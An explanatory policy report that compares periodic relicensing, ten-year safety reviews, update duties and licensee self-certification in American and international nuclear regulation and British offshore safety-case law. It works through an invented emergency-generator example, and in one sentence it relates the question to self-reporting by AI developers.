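# Licensee self-reporting in place of periodic reapproval in nuclear, high-hazard and AI regulation

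## What reapproval, update duties and self-certified records are

Companies that run nuclear reactors, offshore oil platforms or large chemical works generally need a safety regulator's permission before they start. The company that holds the permission is the licensee. The regulator approves a description of the installation as it stands on one day, which soon goes out of date as equipment wears, engineers replace parts and the rules for new installations get stricter. Some regulators therefore grant permission for a fixed term, after which the licensee must get approval again. Others let the permission continue and rely on regular updates to the safety documents, records that the licensee certifies itself, and inspections of a sample of the equipment and paperwork. The equivalence claim is that updates, self-reports and inspection together give as much safety as a fresh approval of the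 whole installation. The claim also matters for advanced AI, because its developers need no licence and mostly report on themselves.

### One plant under three regimes

In a hypothetical example, a licensee receives permission for a plant in year 0. If the grid fails, a 1,000-kilowatt emergency generator has to run the cooling pumps and controls, which together draw 800 kilowatts. The licensee fits bigger pumps in year 3, which add 80 kilowatts, and new control equipment in year 7, which adds 70. In year 12, an extra cooling circuit adds another 70, bringing the total to 1,020 kilowatts, more than the generator can supply. None of the three changes looks large beside the original 200 kilowatts of spare capacity. The standard for new plants also changes in year 9, requiring designers to leave a tenth of the generator's capacity free.

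In the first case, the plant's licence expires every ten years. In year 10 the licensee reapplies for the whole installation, and the regulator's engineers find that a generator carries a load of 950 kilowatts, when the new standard allows it no more than 900. The regulator can refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the licensee buys a bigger generator. If the licensee never reapplies, the plant has to stop operating.

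If the licence instead has no expiry date but requires a full review every ten years, the licensee adds up the figures itself, compares 950 with 900 and proposes a remedy. The regulator reads the result and may press for more. A licensee that files nothing breaks the law, but the licence stays in force and the plant keeps running until the regulator acts.

Under an open-ended licence with updates every two years, the licensee reports the new pumps in year 4 and the new controls in year 8. The year 8 report correctly gives the load as 950 kilowatts out of 1,000. Nobody has to compare that figure with the year 9 standard unless the regulator decides to apply the standard to existing plants.

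The change in year 12 is the difficult one because it comes two years after the last periodic review and eight years before the next. In all three regimes, the safeguard then is ordinary change control, in which somebody has to compare the extra 70 kilowatts with the 50 still spare, not with the 200 in the original calculation. A well-kept running record supports that comparison as well as any other method. A reapproval in year 10 doesn't help if the licensee's engineers still work from the year 0 figures. The ten-yearly review adds a comparison with the newer standard and an occasion to redo the whole calculation. This example favours updates because electrical loads simply add, whereas changes to procedures, staffing and hardware can interact in ways that no running total captures. The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft guide *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, now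 open for comment by member states, gives the cumulative effect of modifications as one reason for a ten-year interval.

### Four questions that tell the instruments apart

The regimes can be compared by who writes the document, who decides, what happens if nobody acts, and which standard applies. They differ least in who writes the document, since the licensee writes the main one in every regime, and most in what happens if nobody acts. Delay and silence count against the licensee if its permission expires, but in its favour if the permission has no expiry date, and the regulator must then find a reason to step in and do so.

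A nuclear plant may also be held to a standard between the original one and today's. This is its licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments that the particular plant must meet. American law defines it at length in the eCFR's *Definitions* for licence renewal (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). The definition includes regulations, orders, licence conditions and exemptions, the design information in the latest safety report, and the licensee's written commitments, such as those made in reply to an enforcement action. Because these additions accumulate, a licensing basis may after thirty years be considerably stricter than the original rules but still less strict than what a regulator would require of a new plant.

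What counts as "today's standard" also depends partly on the country and the plant. A footnote in the IAEA draft explains "current" as the latest revision of the standards applicable to the plant, taking account of the national framework and the licensing basis agreed between the operator and regulator. They also agree before the review which codes it will use. Plants in two countries can therefore both pass a review against current standards after meeting somewhat different tests.

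| Instrument | Who writes the document? | Who decides? | What if nobody acts? | Which standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive reapproval | Licensee, as an application | Regulator, on the whole installation | Permission ends | Usually today's |
| Periodic safety review | Licensee | Regulator examines it; a formal decision may or may not follow | Permission continues; the licensee is in breach if the review is compulsory | Today's, as agreed with the regulator |
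| Update duty | Licensee | Nobody, unless a change needs prior approval | Permission continues; the record goes stale and the licensee is in breach | The licensing basis as it stands |
| Self-certified record | Licensee | Licensee, which signs for it | The certificate is missing; permission normally continues | Whatever rule or fact the certificate covers |

A periodic safety review need not end in a new licence, but it is so large that people mistake it for a reapproval more easily than any other instrument. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), the published guide that the draft would replace, describes it as a comprehensive review of all important aspects of safety, typically carried out every ten years. The draft divides the work into 14 "safety factors", from plant design and ageing to human factors and emergency planning, and allows up to three years for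 the whole review. At the end, the licensee has a list of strengths and deviations and a plan of improvements.

In *Periodic Safety Review process for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), WENRA, the association of nuclear regulators in western Europe, describes the review as a self-assessment. The licensee always performs it, and the regulator checks that it follows national rules and the IAEA's guidance. In some countries, the result informs a decision on renewing the licence or running the plant beyond its planned life. In others, the regulator considers the result as part of ordinary oversight and issues no decision. WENRA treats any licensing procedure that follows as separate from the review.

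Most of these countries attach public participation to formal decisions and not to routine oversight, so people who live near a plant may have a right to be heard on a ten-yearly review in one country but not in another, even though the licensees in both have done much the same engineering work. WENRA defends this arrangement by arguing that a public procedure within the review could blur the licensee's responsibility for safety. That is a fair reason to leave the engineering to the licensee, but a less persuasive reason to limit who sees the result. WENRA acknowledges in the same statement that in some countries the public can send the regulator comments on what the licensee or the regulator has published.

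### Reporting, certifying and setting the rule

People arguing about these regimes often fail to distinguish self-reporting, self-certification and self-regulation. In self-reporting, the licensee supplies facts, such as an emergency load of 950 kilowatts, which an inspector can check with a meter. In self-certification, it vouches for compliance, as when a company officer signs a statement that the load is within the limit. The certificate adds a judgement and identifies who is responsible if that judgement is wrong. In self-regulation, the licensee also chooses the limit, so its report can be accurate and its certificate honest even though the plant's generator is too small.

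The eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports* combines reporting and certification in one rule for American power reactors. Each licensee must keep its final safety analysis report, the long technical document behind its licence, up to date. It must submit revisions every year or six months after each refuelling outage, and never more than 24 months apart. The eCFR's *Updating Final Safety Analysis Reports*, part of a newer American framework for reactors, sets the same maximum. Research reactors and other non-power facilities get five years. The licensee sends replacement pages with a mark in the margin beside each change, and an authorized officer certifies either that the pages accurately present the changes since the last submission or that there were no changes.

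That certificate's wording requires the officer to vouch for the record, but not to certify that the plant meets today's standards or that the changes taken together were wise. The record can also be out of date, because a revision need only cover changes made up to six months before the filing date. A modification that just misses one cut-off can take about thirty months to appear in the safety report, though the regulator may learn of it sooner by another route.

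The line between self-certification and self-regulation is less clear than the definitions suggest. American nuclear licensees may make some changes without asking first if the changes stay below a threshold in the regulations. The licensee judges whether they do and lists them afterwards. This is still self-certification, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the threshold, but whoever chooses the calculation method has some influence over whether a change falls below it. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), a proposal that the NRC published in July 2026 would let licensees change certain methods that previously needed its review, if they adopt an acceptable programme for validating them. Licensees would then have more say in how they measure their own compliance, though the NRC would still write the rules.

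### Safety cases and the ways of checking them

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough for a stated use. Part of the safety case for the invented plant would argue that the pumps keep running if the grid fails, because the generator starts in time (supported by test records) and can carry the load (supported by a calculation). The licensing basis lists the requirements the plant must meet, while the safety case gives the reasons for believing that the plant, run as the licensee describes, will not cause unacceptable harm to anyone. A plant can meet every listed requirement while its safety case still has a gap, for instance because nobody considered flooding in the generator room.

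Inspection means that the regulator's staff examine equipment, records or people at work, nearly always a sample. Verification means checking a report against evidence that the reporting party does not control. An inspector who reads "950 kilowatts" in the licensee's log has inspected the log, but she has not verified the figure, which she could do by putting her own meter on the cable. When WENRA writes that regulators "independently verify" a periodic safety review, it is referring to conformity with regulations and guidance, much of which an official can check at a desk using only the licensee's papers.

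A third-party audit is a check by a body other than the regulator or the licensee, such as an engineering firm. The definition does not specify who pays the auditor or whether the auditor takes its own measurements. An auditor who works only from the licensee's files is in the same position as the inspector with the log.

### Two hard cases

A British offshore platform's safety case lasts for the lifetime of the installation, according to *Thorough Reviews* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The company in charge, called the duty holder in British law, must review the case within five years of its acceptance or of the last such review, and then send the HSE a summary. This five-yearly review superficially resembles a periodic safety review done twice as often.

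On the four questions, the duty holder both writes the review and draws its conclusions. If it does nothing, it is in breach, but the safety case stands. The standard tends towards today's, since the review should take account of new knowledge as well as changes to the installation. HSE makes a decision when the duty holder revises the case for a material change, but only on the parts that cover the change, and such a revision does not restart the five-year review period. "Review duty" is the better name for this arrangement, because the law obliges the duty holder to reconsider the whole case and HSE receives a self-report that it has done so. It is plainly not reapproval, and not quite a periodic safety review, because HSE does not routinely receive the full document. HSE can direct a review if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation, but it needs information from outside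 the summary to form that suspicion. The separate duty to revise the case as the installation changes is an ordinary update duty.

The American reactor licence is hard to classify for the opposite reason. The law limits the first term to 40 years and the regulations allow renewals of up to 20, according to the NRC's *Periodic Safety Review*, an older paper comparing American practice with the IAEA's. Renewal is like a reapproval in that the licence expires unless the NRC grants the licensee's application. But the safety part of the application, which is separate from the environmental review, deals with ageing. The licensee has to show that it will manage the effects of ageing so as to maintain the existing licensing basis.

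At the invented plant, the reviewers would check whether the generator's cables will last another twenty years, and the licensee would revisit any relevant calculation that assumed a 40-year life. The reviewers would not consider whether 1,000 kilowatts is enough by the standard of year 9, unless the regulator had already imposed that standard on existing plants. The review does take account of new knowledge about ageing. The NRC paper describes how NRC staff widened a cable programme, which had covered 2 to 35 kilovolts, to anything above 480 volts, after experience showed that damp or otherwise harsh conditions could also degrade the insulation of lower-voltage cables. This is a real review that can end in refusal, but it is not comprehensive. The four questions don't show this, because none of them asks how much of the plant the regulator examines. The word "comprehensive" is needed to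 specify that, and a licence with an expiry date does not automatically involve a comprehensive review.

Reapproval can be rare even when a license has an expiry date. The two units at Point Beach in Wisconsin started up in 1970 and 1973 and won their first renewals in 2005. Their second renewals run to 2050 and 2053, as Eurasia Review's *Point Beach Units Cleared For 80 Years Of Operation* reports. The NRC (2026) proposed longer renewal terms in July, which Nuclear News reports as 40 years instead of 20. The final rule should come in December, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). If it keeps the 40-year term, a reactor could run from its fortieth year to its eightieth on one renewal.

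## Ten-year nuclear safety reviews and the American case for doing without them

A reactor changes during the forty years before its licence is renewed, and engineers learn more about it. Many countries therefore require a full reassessment about every ten years, but the United States does not. The NRC helped write the international guidance on these reviews, but argues that its own rules and inspections serve the same purpose continuously. It presented that argument topic by topic to a team of foreign regulators in 2010, so the claim is easier to examine for nuclear power than for most industries.

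### How a ten-year review runs

The licensee's staff assess the plant under 14 safety factors, which the NRC's comparison paper lists as they stood in the IAEA's 2003 guide. Four concern the hardware: its design, actual condition and ageing, and whether equipment is qualified for the conditions it would have to work in. Three are types of analysis. Deterministic analysis works through a fixed set of accidents to show that the plant can withstand them, probabilistic assessment estimates how often accidents would happen and from what causes, and hazard analysis covers threats such as fire and flooding. Two more cover the plant's safety record and what the licensee has learned from research and other plants. The remaining five are organisation, procedures, human factors, emergency planning and the plant's radiological effect on the environment.

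Several factors can apply to the same machine. In year 10 the emergency generator at the invented plant carries 950 of its 1,000 kilowatts. Under plant design, the licensee compares the remaining 50-kilowatt margin with the tenth that the newer standard requires. Under actual condition, it checks that the generator can still deliver 1,000 kilowatts after ten years of wear. Under hazard analysis, it uses current flood data to check whether water could reach the generator room, and under probabilistic assessment, it estimates how much of the risk of core damage depends on the generator. An engineer might tolerate a thin margin, a worn engine or a low-lying room on its own, but a plant with all three could lose its emergency power in the same storm that brings down the grid.

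The review therefore ends with a global assessment, in which the licensee considers all the unresolved shortcomings together, alongside the plant's strengths and the planned corrections. The licensee draws up a single plan of improvements and makes what the guide calls a "risk judgment" about whether the plant can acceptably keep running with the shortcomings that remain after the improvements. It must also show how well the plant maintains defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause a release of radioactivity) in controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the fuel and confining radioactive material.

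*The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC published in May 2026 for the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, lists four things a licensee should determine in each review under the IAEA's current guide, issued in 2013. They are whether the plant's equipment and arrangements will keep it safe until the next review, how far the plant conforms to current national and international standards, which improvements it needs and by when, and whether its safety documents are still valid. A plant that falls short of a current standard does not necessarily have to close.

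NRC staff read one utility's summary and foreign regulators' evaluations of four reviews to see what such reviews produce, and listed 51 issues. Some called for new hardware, such as unpowered devices that remove hydrogen after an accident, an instrument to detect a puncture in the reactor vessel, and stronger earthquake supports for electrical cabinets and batteries. One operator was considering new emergency diesel generators. Other issues called for fresh analysis of fires, explosions, oil spills and freezing pipes. A few, like the supply of spare parts, are matters any competent operator should deal with in an ordinary year. The list doesn't show how many of the improvements the licensees would have made without the reviews.

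### What the United States does instead

The IAEA's 2003 guide allowed for other arrangements, such as a systematic programme that deals with safety issues, significant events and new standards as they arise. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011) says the NRC relied on this passage when the foreign regulators visited.

The NRC had earlier tried something closer to the ten-year review. In 1977 it began a Systematic Evaluation Program because it was concerned that older plants differed from newer standards in ways that affected safety. In 1984 its staff reported 27 lessons and proposed a successor. The successor reached only the pilot stage before the agency moved many of the issues into a programme for problems common to several plants. When the Commission wrote the licence renewal rule in the early 1990s, it considered a comprehensive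 review that would bring each plant closer to current standards, but decided against it, partly because it believed its existing programmes already gave the public adequate protection.

That decision explains why renewal deals with so little besides ageing. *U.S. Approach to Enhancing Safety*, an NRC white paper for the same 2010 visit, gives two principles. The first is that ordinary regulation keeps each plant's licensing basis adequate, except possibly for ageing and a few issues specific to the later years. The second is that the plant must keep to that licensing basis throughout the renewed term. If the first principle holds, a second examination at renewal would only repeat work the NRC has already done. Even the 40-year first term was set for economic and antitrust reasons, though engineers then based many of their safety calculations on it.

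Much therefore depends on how the licensee and the NRC handle changes during the term. Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules sets eight tests, listed in the NRC's national report, for whether a licensee needs approval before making a change. The licensee needs approval if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. It also needs approval if the change could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result, would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or would depart from the method of calculation used in the safety analysis. The licensee's engineers must first establish that a change is safe, and the tests then determine whether the NRC must review it too.

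At the invented plant, the bigger pumps added in year 3 leave 120 kilowatts spare, so the licensee could reasonably conclude that the change needs no approval. The year 12 cooling circuit would overload the generator and would need NRC approval. At least every two years, the licensee reports the changes it has made without approval, and NRC inspectors examine a sample. The licensee also includes these changes in its updated safety report, along with any analysis the NRC has requested of a new safety issue. Under another rule, licensees regularly adopt newer editions of some engineering codes, but neither reporting duty requires them to compare the whole plant with what a regulator would now expect of a new one.

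New knowledge reaches the plants mainly through the NRC. In 2010, according to the IAEA, American reactors were reporting about 500 events a year, and the NRC investigated around 4 per cent of them in depth. The agency can also act quickly. After a reactor shut down automatically on 28 March 2010 in an incident involving the control power for circuit breakers, the NRC notified all licensees of the problem on 14 April. Waiting for the next ten-year review would have been much slower, although a country can have both periodic reviews and prompt notices. The United States also had 104 reactors to learn from, far more than most countries with periodic reviews.

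The industry also runs its own peer review. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose staff assess each member plant every two years with experienced people from other plants. They review areas such as maintenance, engineering, training and safety culture, and NRC staff read their reports to check that government inspectors are noticing similar problems. According to the NRC's white paper, the typical plant of the early 1980s ran at 63 per cent of capacity and had six automatic shutdowns a year, whereas by 2010 the median was above 92 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for these large gains, but the figures measure how well people run the plants, and a plant can run without interruption for years even if its emergency generator is too small for the accident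 it is meant to handle.

### The NRC's comparison of the two systems

For the 2010 mission, NRC staff compared the American programmes with each of the 14 safety factors in a table and noted any potential gaps. They entered "None identified" for 11 factors, commented on the other three and on the global assessment, and concluded that there were no significant gaps.

The staff's comments are more informative than the conclusion. On plant design, a periodic review compares the plant with current international standards. The staff noted that the NRC had not historically reviewed those standards and relied on its own regulations and its contacts with foreign regulators. On probabilistic assessment, they noted that every American plant had a risk assessment covering at least internal failures at full power, but no rule required operating plants to have one or keep it up to date. They did not consider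 this a significant gap in practice, because licensees regularly used the assessments to support requests for licence changes. On organisation, they explained that the NRC examines performance and administration but not how the company is organised, because organisational problems should eventually show up in the plant's results. The NRC does not write a global assessment every ten years, though it assesses each plant's performance every year.

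Most of those entries concern what a periodic review adds to good day-to-day oversight: a comparison with outside standards, an up-to-date estimate of risk, and a judgement about the plant as a whole. The two systems match well on procedures, emergency drills and radiation monitoring, which any regulator would inspect regularly anyway. Counting factors gives all 14 the same weight, so the systems look more alike than they are.

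The staff also tried to compare results. They could not readily obtain the reviews that foreign licensees had submitted, so they worked from the five summaries and evaluations described above. Two of these were not in English, and the staff had one partly translated and the other informally translated. They found that every issue was in an area that had received similar attention from the NRC, but acknowledged that this was "not an exhaustive comparison".

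It was also a lenient test. If a foreign licensee discovers that one plant's generator has too little margin, the finding lies in an area that American inspectors cover, because they inspect generators, but they might still have missed the problem. A stricter test would be to take the defects that periodic reviews found at particular plants, look for them at similar American plants, and count how many the NRC already knew about.

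### What the foreign regulators replied

The IAEA mission, which included regulators from 14 countries, described the American system as comprehensive and consistent, and singled out its inspection programme and its use of operating experience as good practices. On periodic reviews, the mission made only a suggestion, that the NRC should use lessons from other countries' reviews in its own assessments. The NRC had already proposed something very similar in its paper.

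The mission nevertheless said more bluntly than its hosts that no American rule required licensees to carry out their own comprehensive reviews at regular intervals. Such a review would check whether the plant had kept adequate safety margins, whether the best available methods confirmed them, and whether the management processes that affect safety were up to date. The mission emphasized the licensee's role because the people who run a plant every day benefit from working out its weaknesses for themselves, even if an NRC inspector already understands them very well. It added that periodic reviews had proved useful for training younger engineers.

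Two other passages in the mission's report matter more for the equivalence claim. The first is about computer models. NRC approvals generally last for the life of the plant, so if an old model shows that a reactor meets the limits, the NRC cannot make the licensee use a better one unless it shows a significant safety issue with the earlier approval. The mission thought that this did not fully comply with IAEA standards and suggested time limits on the approval of models. The second is about upgrades. Some American licensees had voluntarily replaced buried pipes, installed new diesel generators or modernised their control rooms, but licensees overall appeared to be doing less than those in many other countries with ageing plants. The mission called this an observation and gave no figures, so it is the informed opinion of people who regulate such plants.

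The NRC later returned to foreign reviews with a small pilot and a supplementary evaluation, again using a sample of summary reports, and published the findings in April 2015. Its staff concluded that the American approach would detect and correct the plant-specific problems in those summaries if they occurred at American plants, and that the rules needed no change. This comes closer to the stricter test because it deals with problems at particular plants. But it is still the agency's prediction of its own performance, and the NRC does not report having gone to American plants to look for the same problems.

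In its national report of May 2026, the NRC maintains that the United States achieves the objectives of periodic reviews on an ongoing basis. It also writes that the IAEA's 2010 mission "concluded" that American licence renewal and regulation sufficiently meet those objectives. The mission was less convinced than this suggests. In its discussion of periodic reviews, it attributed that conclusion to the NRC. Its own view was that the American programmes are "intended to ensure" that the goals are met, and it asked for further attention to the differences between the two approaches and the benefits of each. It did accept that the NRC had chosen an alternative, and it did not ask the NRC to adopt periodic reviews.

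### Four premises

The American argument depends on four premises, and so does any other version of the equivalence claim:

1. Changes to the installation reach the regulator.
2. The licensee's reports are true and complete.
3. Somebody checks enough of them against the installation itself.
4. Somebody judges the whole installation against current knowledge.

A licensee may fail to notice that a change needs reporting, or may report it wrongly. Inspectors may choose the wrong sample. Even if the licensee reports every change accurately and inspectors verify all of them, no one may ask whether the plant is still safe enough, as with the invented plant's accurate report in year 8.

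### Who judges the whole plant?

The NRC agrees that a regulator benefits from periodically evaluating a plant in depth, and says that it does this every year, more often than anyone else. Twice a year, senior staff review each plant's inspection findings and the performance indicators that the licensee reports, then send the licensee a letter with their assessment. Every three years, inspectors also examine selected components to verify the original design and any later modifications.

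These exercises are serious, but the annual assessment mostly covers how well the licensee runs the plant under its existing requirements, and the component inspection mostly covers whether the generator can do what its design basis requires. The invented plant could pass both without anyone asking whether its margin is still acceptable.

The NRC can still raise the requirements, and it has done so. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire protection rules in 1981. In 1983, the breakers that should have shut down a reactor at the Salem plant failed twice, and the NRC then required additional protection against such failures. In both cases the agency judged plants against new knowledge, but on one subject across many plants, and after something had gone wrong. A periodic review can find a combination of weaknesses peculiar to one site before an incident draws attention to it.

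Flooding and earthquakes are a good test of this approach. In 2010 NRC staff recorded no gap under hazard analysis, although a periodic review should use current methods and knowledge for this factor. The American entry described an assessment at the original licensing, a one-off study of external hazards after a 1988 letter, and regular inspections of things like flood protection. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, less than five months after the mission left, the NRC used its power to demand written information from licensees and had them re-evaluate their seismic and flooding hazards with current methods. The agency could therefore get a new assessment when it wanted one, but it took a disaster in another country to prompt it. Periodic reviews did not guarantee timely reassessment either, since European regulators issued a paper in 2013 on how such reviews should take account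 of Fukushima.

If the NRC reaches a fresh judgement about a plant's safety, the backfit rule limits when it can require changes. A backfit is a change to a plant or its procedures that results from a new or altered NRC requirement. The agency first issued the rule in 1970 and revised it substantially in 1985 and 1988, partly because it had imposed several requirements after Three Mile Island without properly analysing their effects. The NRC may order a change without weighing the cost if the plant is out of compliance, if adequate protection of the public requires the change, or if the agency is redefining what counts as adequate. In all other cases, it must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that this increase justifies the cost.

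Suppose the NRC wants the invented plant to have a bigger generator. The plant complies with its licence, and the agency doesn't regard the small margin as a failure of adequate protection, so the new requirement has to pass the cost test. The generator costs $5 million and would reduce the chance of a severe accident by one in a million per year. If such an accident would do $50 billion of harm, the expected benefit is $50,000 a year, or $1 million over twenty years (ignoring discounting), so the NRC can't require the generator on cost grounds. If the reduction were ten times as large, the benefit would be $10 million and the generator would be worth buying. The result depends almost entirely on an estimate of risk, and in 2010 no rule required licensees to keep their risk assessments up to date.

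Other countries' systems also weigh the cost of improvements. The aims of one foreign periodic review, which the NRC quotes with approval, include identifying where improvements "would be beneficial at justifiable cost". A foreign licensee might do the same calculation and decide to keep its old generator, but the review obliges it to make the comparison, explain the shortfall and defend its decision to the regulator. In the United States, NRC staff have to suspect a problem, gather evidence and show that the benefit is substantial before the licensee has to do anything. Some worthwhile changes will fail that test because each one is small, and others will never be tested because nobody has made the comparison.

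Lifelong approval of computer models makes this harder. The NRC must show a significant safety issue before it can require a better model, but that model may be the easiest way to discover the issue. The agency can get around this by doing its own calculations or demanding information, as it did over flooding, but it has to start either process itself.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. If every new idea in reactor safety became an order, engineers would spend their time on paperwork and minor modifications, some of which could introduce new faults. The rule also did not stop all new requirements. The IAEA mission counted 23 rule amendments that applied to existing power plants between 2006 and October 2010. And because Congress never defined "adequate protection", the Commission can raise that minimum without a cost test when it thinks the evidence warrants it. In 1989 a federal appeals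 court accepted that the agency could judge this case by case. This flexibility also makes it hard for anyone outside the agency to show that a particular plant has fallen below the minimum.

The fourth premise therefore holds only in part. The NRC regularly judges every plant against that plant's licensing basis, and judges the industry against new knowledge one issue at a time, but nobody has a standing duty to judge each plant as a whole against current knowledge. So the NRC has not shown that its system is equivalent to ten-year reviews. This gap doesn't establish that American reactors are more dangerous, because neither the NRC nor the mission compared accident risk under the two systems, and quick responses to operating experience may prevent more accidents than a ten-year review would.

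### Longer renewals

The longer renewal terms are part of a 553-page rule that the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026, which combines 17 sets of changes, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. An executive order of May 2025 had told the agency to reconsider how long renewed licences can last in light of operating experience and data on ageing. In a separate proposal the same day, the NRC said it would remove the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable". The 2010 mission had wanted the agency to apply that principle more widely. Agency officials argue that it has led to excessive caution at very low doses, and they would keep the existing dose limits.

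Part of the larger rule also concerns backfitting. The NRC has an internal committee that checks whether staff proposals comply with its backfit policy. *Annual Report on the Review Activities of the Committee* (King, 2026), sent to the commissioners by the agency's executive director for operations, lists one complex review in the year to May 2026. The proposal under review would stop the NRC from ordering changes to certified reactor designs merely to make plants more alike, and the committee found no backfit concerns. The proposal would affect plants built to certified designs, not the older reactors that now need renewals, but it would give the agency fewer grounds for demanding changes.

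The NRC reports that by 2025, 97 American reactors had received a first renewal, and 13 of the 94 still operating had received a second. Longer renewal terms would have little effect on how often reactors are compared with current standards, because renewal never included a general comparison, but they would give the NRC fewer occasions to review ageing as a whole. Requirements that the NRC imposes during a renewal review to manage ageing do not count as backfits, as it explained in 2010. If engineers discovered a new form of cable decay ten years into a 40-year renewal, the agency could still order licensees to deal with it, but the order would first have to pass the cost test unless the agency invoked compliance or adequate protection.

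## Review duties in place of reacceptance at offshore platforms and chemical plants

British offshore platforms once needed periodic reacceptance and no longer do, so they come closer to allowing a before-and-after comparison than American reactors, which never had a compulsory ten-yearly review. Under regulations made in 1992, the duty holder had to send a platform's safety case back to HSE every three years for acceptance. Since 2006, one acceptance has lasted for the life of the installation. HSE wanted its specialists to spend less time reading safety cases and more time inspecting platforms, and it has since reviewed the effects of the change.

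### From three-yearly resubmission to a single acceptance

On 6 July 1988, a leak of oil and gas on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. The 1992 regulations put this into law and added the three-yearly update. The update came close to comprehensive reapproval, because HSE's specialists regularly received the whole document and had to make a decision about it.

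*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, which took effect in April 2006, ended the updates. The operator of a new production platform still has to send HSE a safety case at least six months before starting up, and can't start until HSE accepts it. After that, the duty holder revises the case "when appropriate". If a revision makes a material change, the duty holder must send HSE a marked-up version at least three months ahead, and the revision has no effect until HSE accepts it. The regulations also introduced the five-yearly review and gave the duty holder 28 days after finishing it to send HSE the summary.

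The regulations don't define a material change. Moving a production platform to a new location counts as one, but drilling or working on a well does not. In other cases, the duty holder makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. An American nuclear licensee similarly decides whether a modification needs approval, but it has eight tests to apply.

Besides directing a review, HSE can order a revision at any time. It then has to explain why it thinks the revision is necessary and allow at least 28 days. If it rejects what the duty holder then sends, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform has to stop operating until HSE lifts the suspension, even if the duty holder appeals. These are stronger powers than the NRC has under the backfit rule, since HSE doesn't first have to show that a revision would pass a cost test. (Cost comes in elsewhere, because British law requires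 duty holders to reduce risks only as far as is reasonably practicable.)

The 2015 regulations kept this arrangement, including the summary that duty holders had been required to send HSE since the 2005 regulations. The 2015 regulations implemented a European directive that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. The directive drew heavily on the British system, so it mainly added requirements on environmental damage and a written company policy on preventing major accidents. The 2005 regulations now apply only to internal waters such as estuaries, where nobody currently produces oil or gas.

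Suppose the invented plant's generator were on a platform. Under the 1992 regulations, HSE would receive the whole safety case in year 9, when the generator carries 950 of its 1,000 kilowatts and the stricter standard has just taken effect. One of HSE's electrical specialists could object. Under the later regulations, the duty holder might reasonably decide that neither the pumps nor the controls were a material change. The duty holder should notice the problem at its year 10 review, but HSE would learn of it only if the summary mentioned the generator or an inspector asked about it.

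HSE has some safeguards against a careless review. It expects the review team to be suitably qualified and to include some people who neither run the installation nor maintain its safety case. HSE's *Thorough review inspection guide* gives inspectors criteria for rating the duty holder's performance. An inspector can therefore check whether competent people carried out the review properly, which is easier than repeating their assessment.

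### How sixteen submissions became six

In a 2004 impact assessment, HSE said it wanted to relieve "unnecessary burdens" on duty holders and itself, make the safety case more useful to duty holders, and encourage continuous improvement. At a minimum, it wanted to move a significant share of the staff time spent assessing safety cases to inspection and verification. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) illustrates the saving with a production platform that operates for 25 years.

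| Safety case sent to HSE | 1992 regulations | 2005 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 |
| Start of operation | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly update | 6 | 0 |
| Material change | 4 | 4 |
| Combined operations | 3 | 0 |
| Dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 6 |

HSE assumed the numbers of material changes and combined operations (when, for instance, a mobile drilling rig works alongside a platform) rather than counting them on a real platform. It also assumed that two of the four material changes would arrive with three-yearly updates, so it would have received the 16 documents on about 14 occasions.

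HSE has less to read than before, but the reduction is smaller than the fall from 16 submissions to 6 suggests. Only six of the ten submissions saved come from ending the updates. The other four became notifications, which duty holders still have to write and HSE still receives but no longer has to accept. The table also omits the five-yearly reviews, which would produce four or five summaries over the same period.

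Under the 2005 regulations, duty holders send HSE fewer documents. The savings were meant to fund more inspections, but HSE has no duty to carry them out. A government could instead use the savings to cut HSE's budget, and duty holders would then face less assessment without more inspection.

### What the 2020 review could show

HSE concluded that it had met all its original aims. HSE had chosen what it called a "light touch" evaluation, because no company was still operating under the 2005 regulations, and combined it with research on the 2015 regulations. An expert carried out a desktop review of the earlier history. In the summer of 2019, HSE also ran three online surveys, which drew 27 responses from duty holders and others in the industry, 17 from safety representatives and 14 from its own inspectors. It then held workshops, attended by 23 people in total, and 14 individual interviews.

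Twenty of the 21 respondents who answered the question in the industry survey agreed that safety cases were the most effective way to control major accident hazards, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors. The only person who disagreed, from a company that runs production platforms, said that the whole safety management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". HSE gave this view little weight because nobody else had expressed it.

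None of the surveys included a question on whether lifelong acceptance worked better than resubmission every three years. A respondent could agree that safety cases are the best way to control hazards and still want HSE to bring back the three-yearly update. Respondents also had a stake in the answer, since the present rules save duty holders work and the inspectors were assessing their own employer's system. The safety representatives had less to gain, but there were only 14 answers from them.

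HSE reports that the change enabled it to move "a significant amount of resources" to inspection and verification, but it gives no number of inspections or staff hours before and after 2006, and no accident figures. It says only that "it could thus be argued" that more inspection helps improve safety. This is plausible, because an inspector on a platform can see a corroded pipe that the safety case describes as sound. HSE also worried that specialists who mostly read documents would encourage "paper safety" at the expense of actual safety. But this was HSE's stated reason for the change, and the review doesn't test it.

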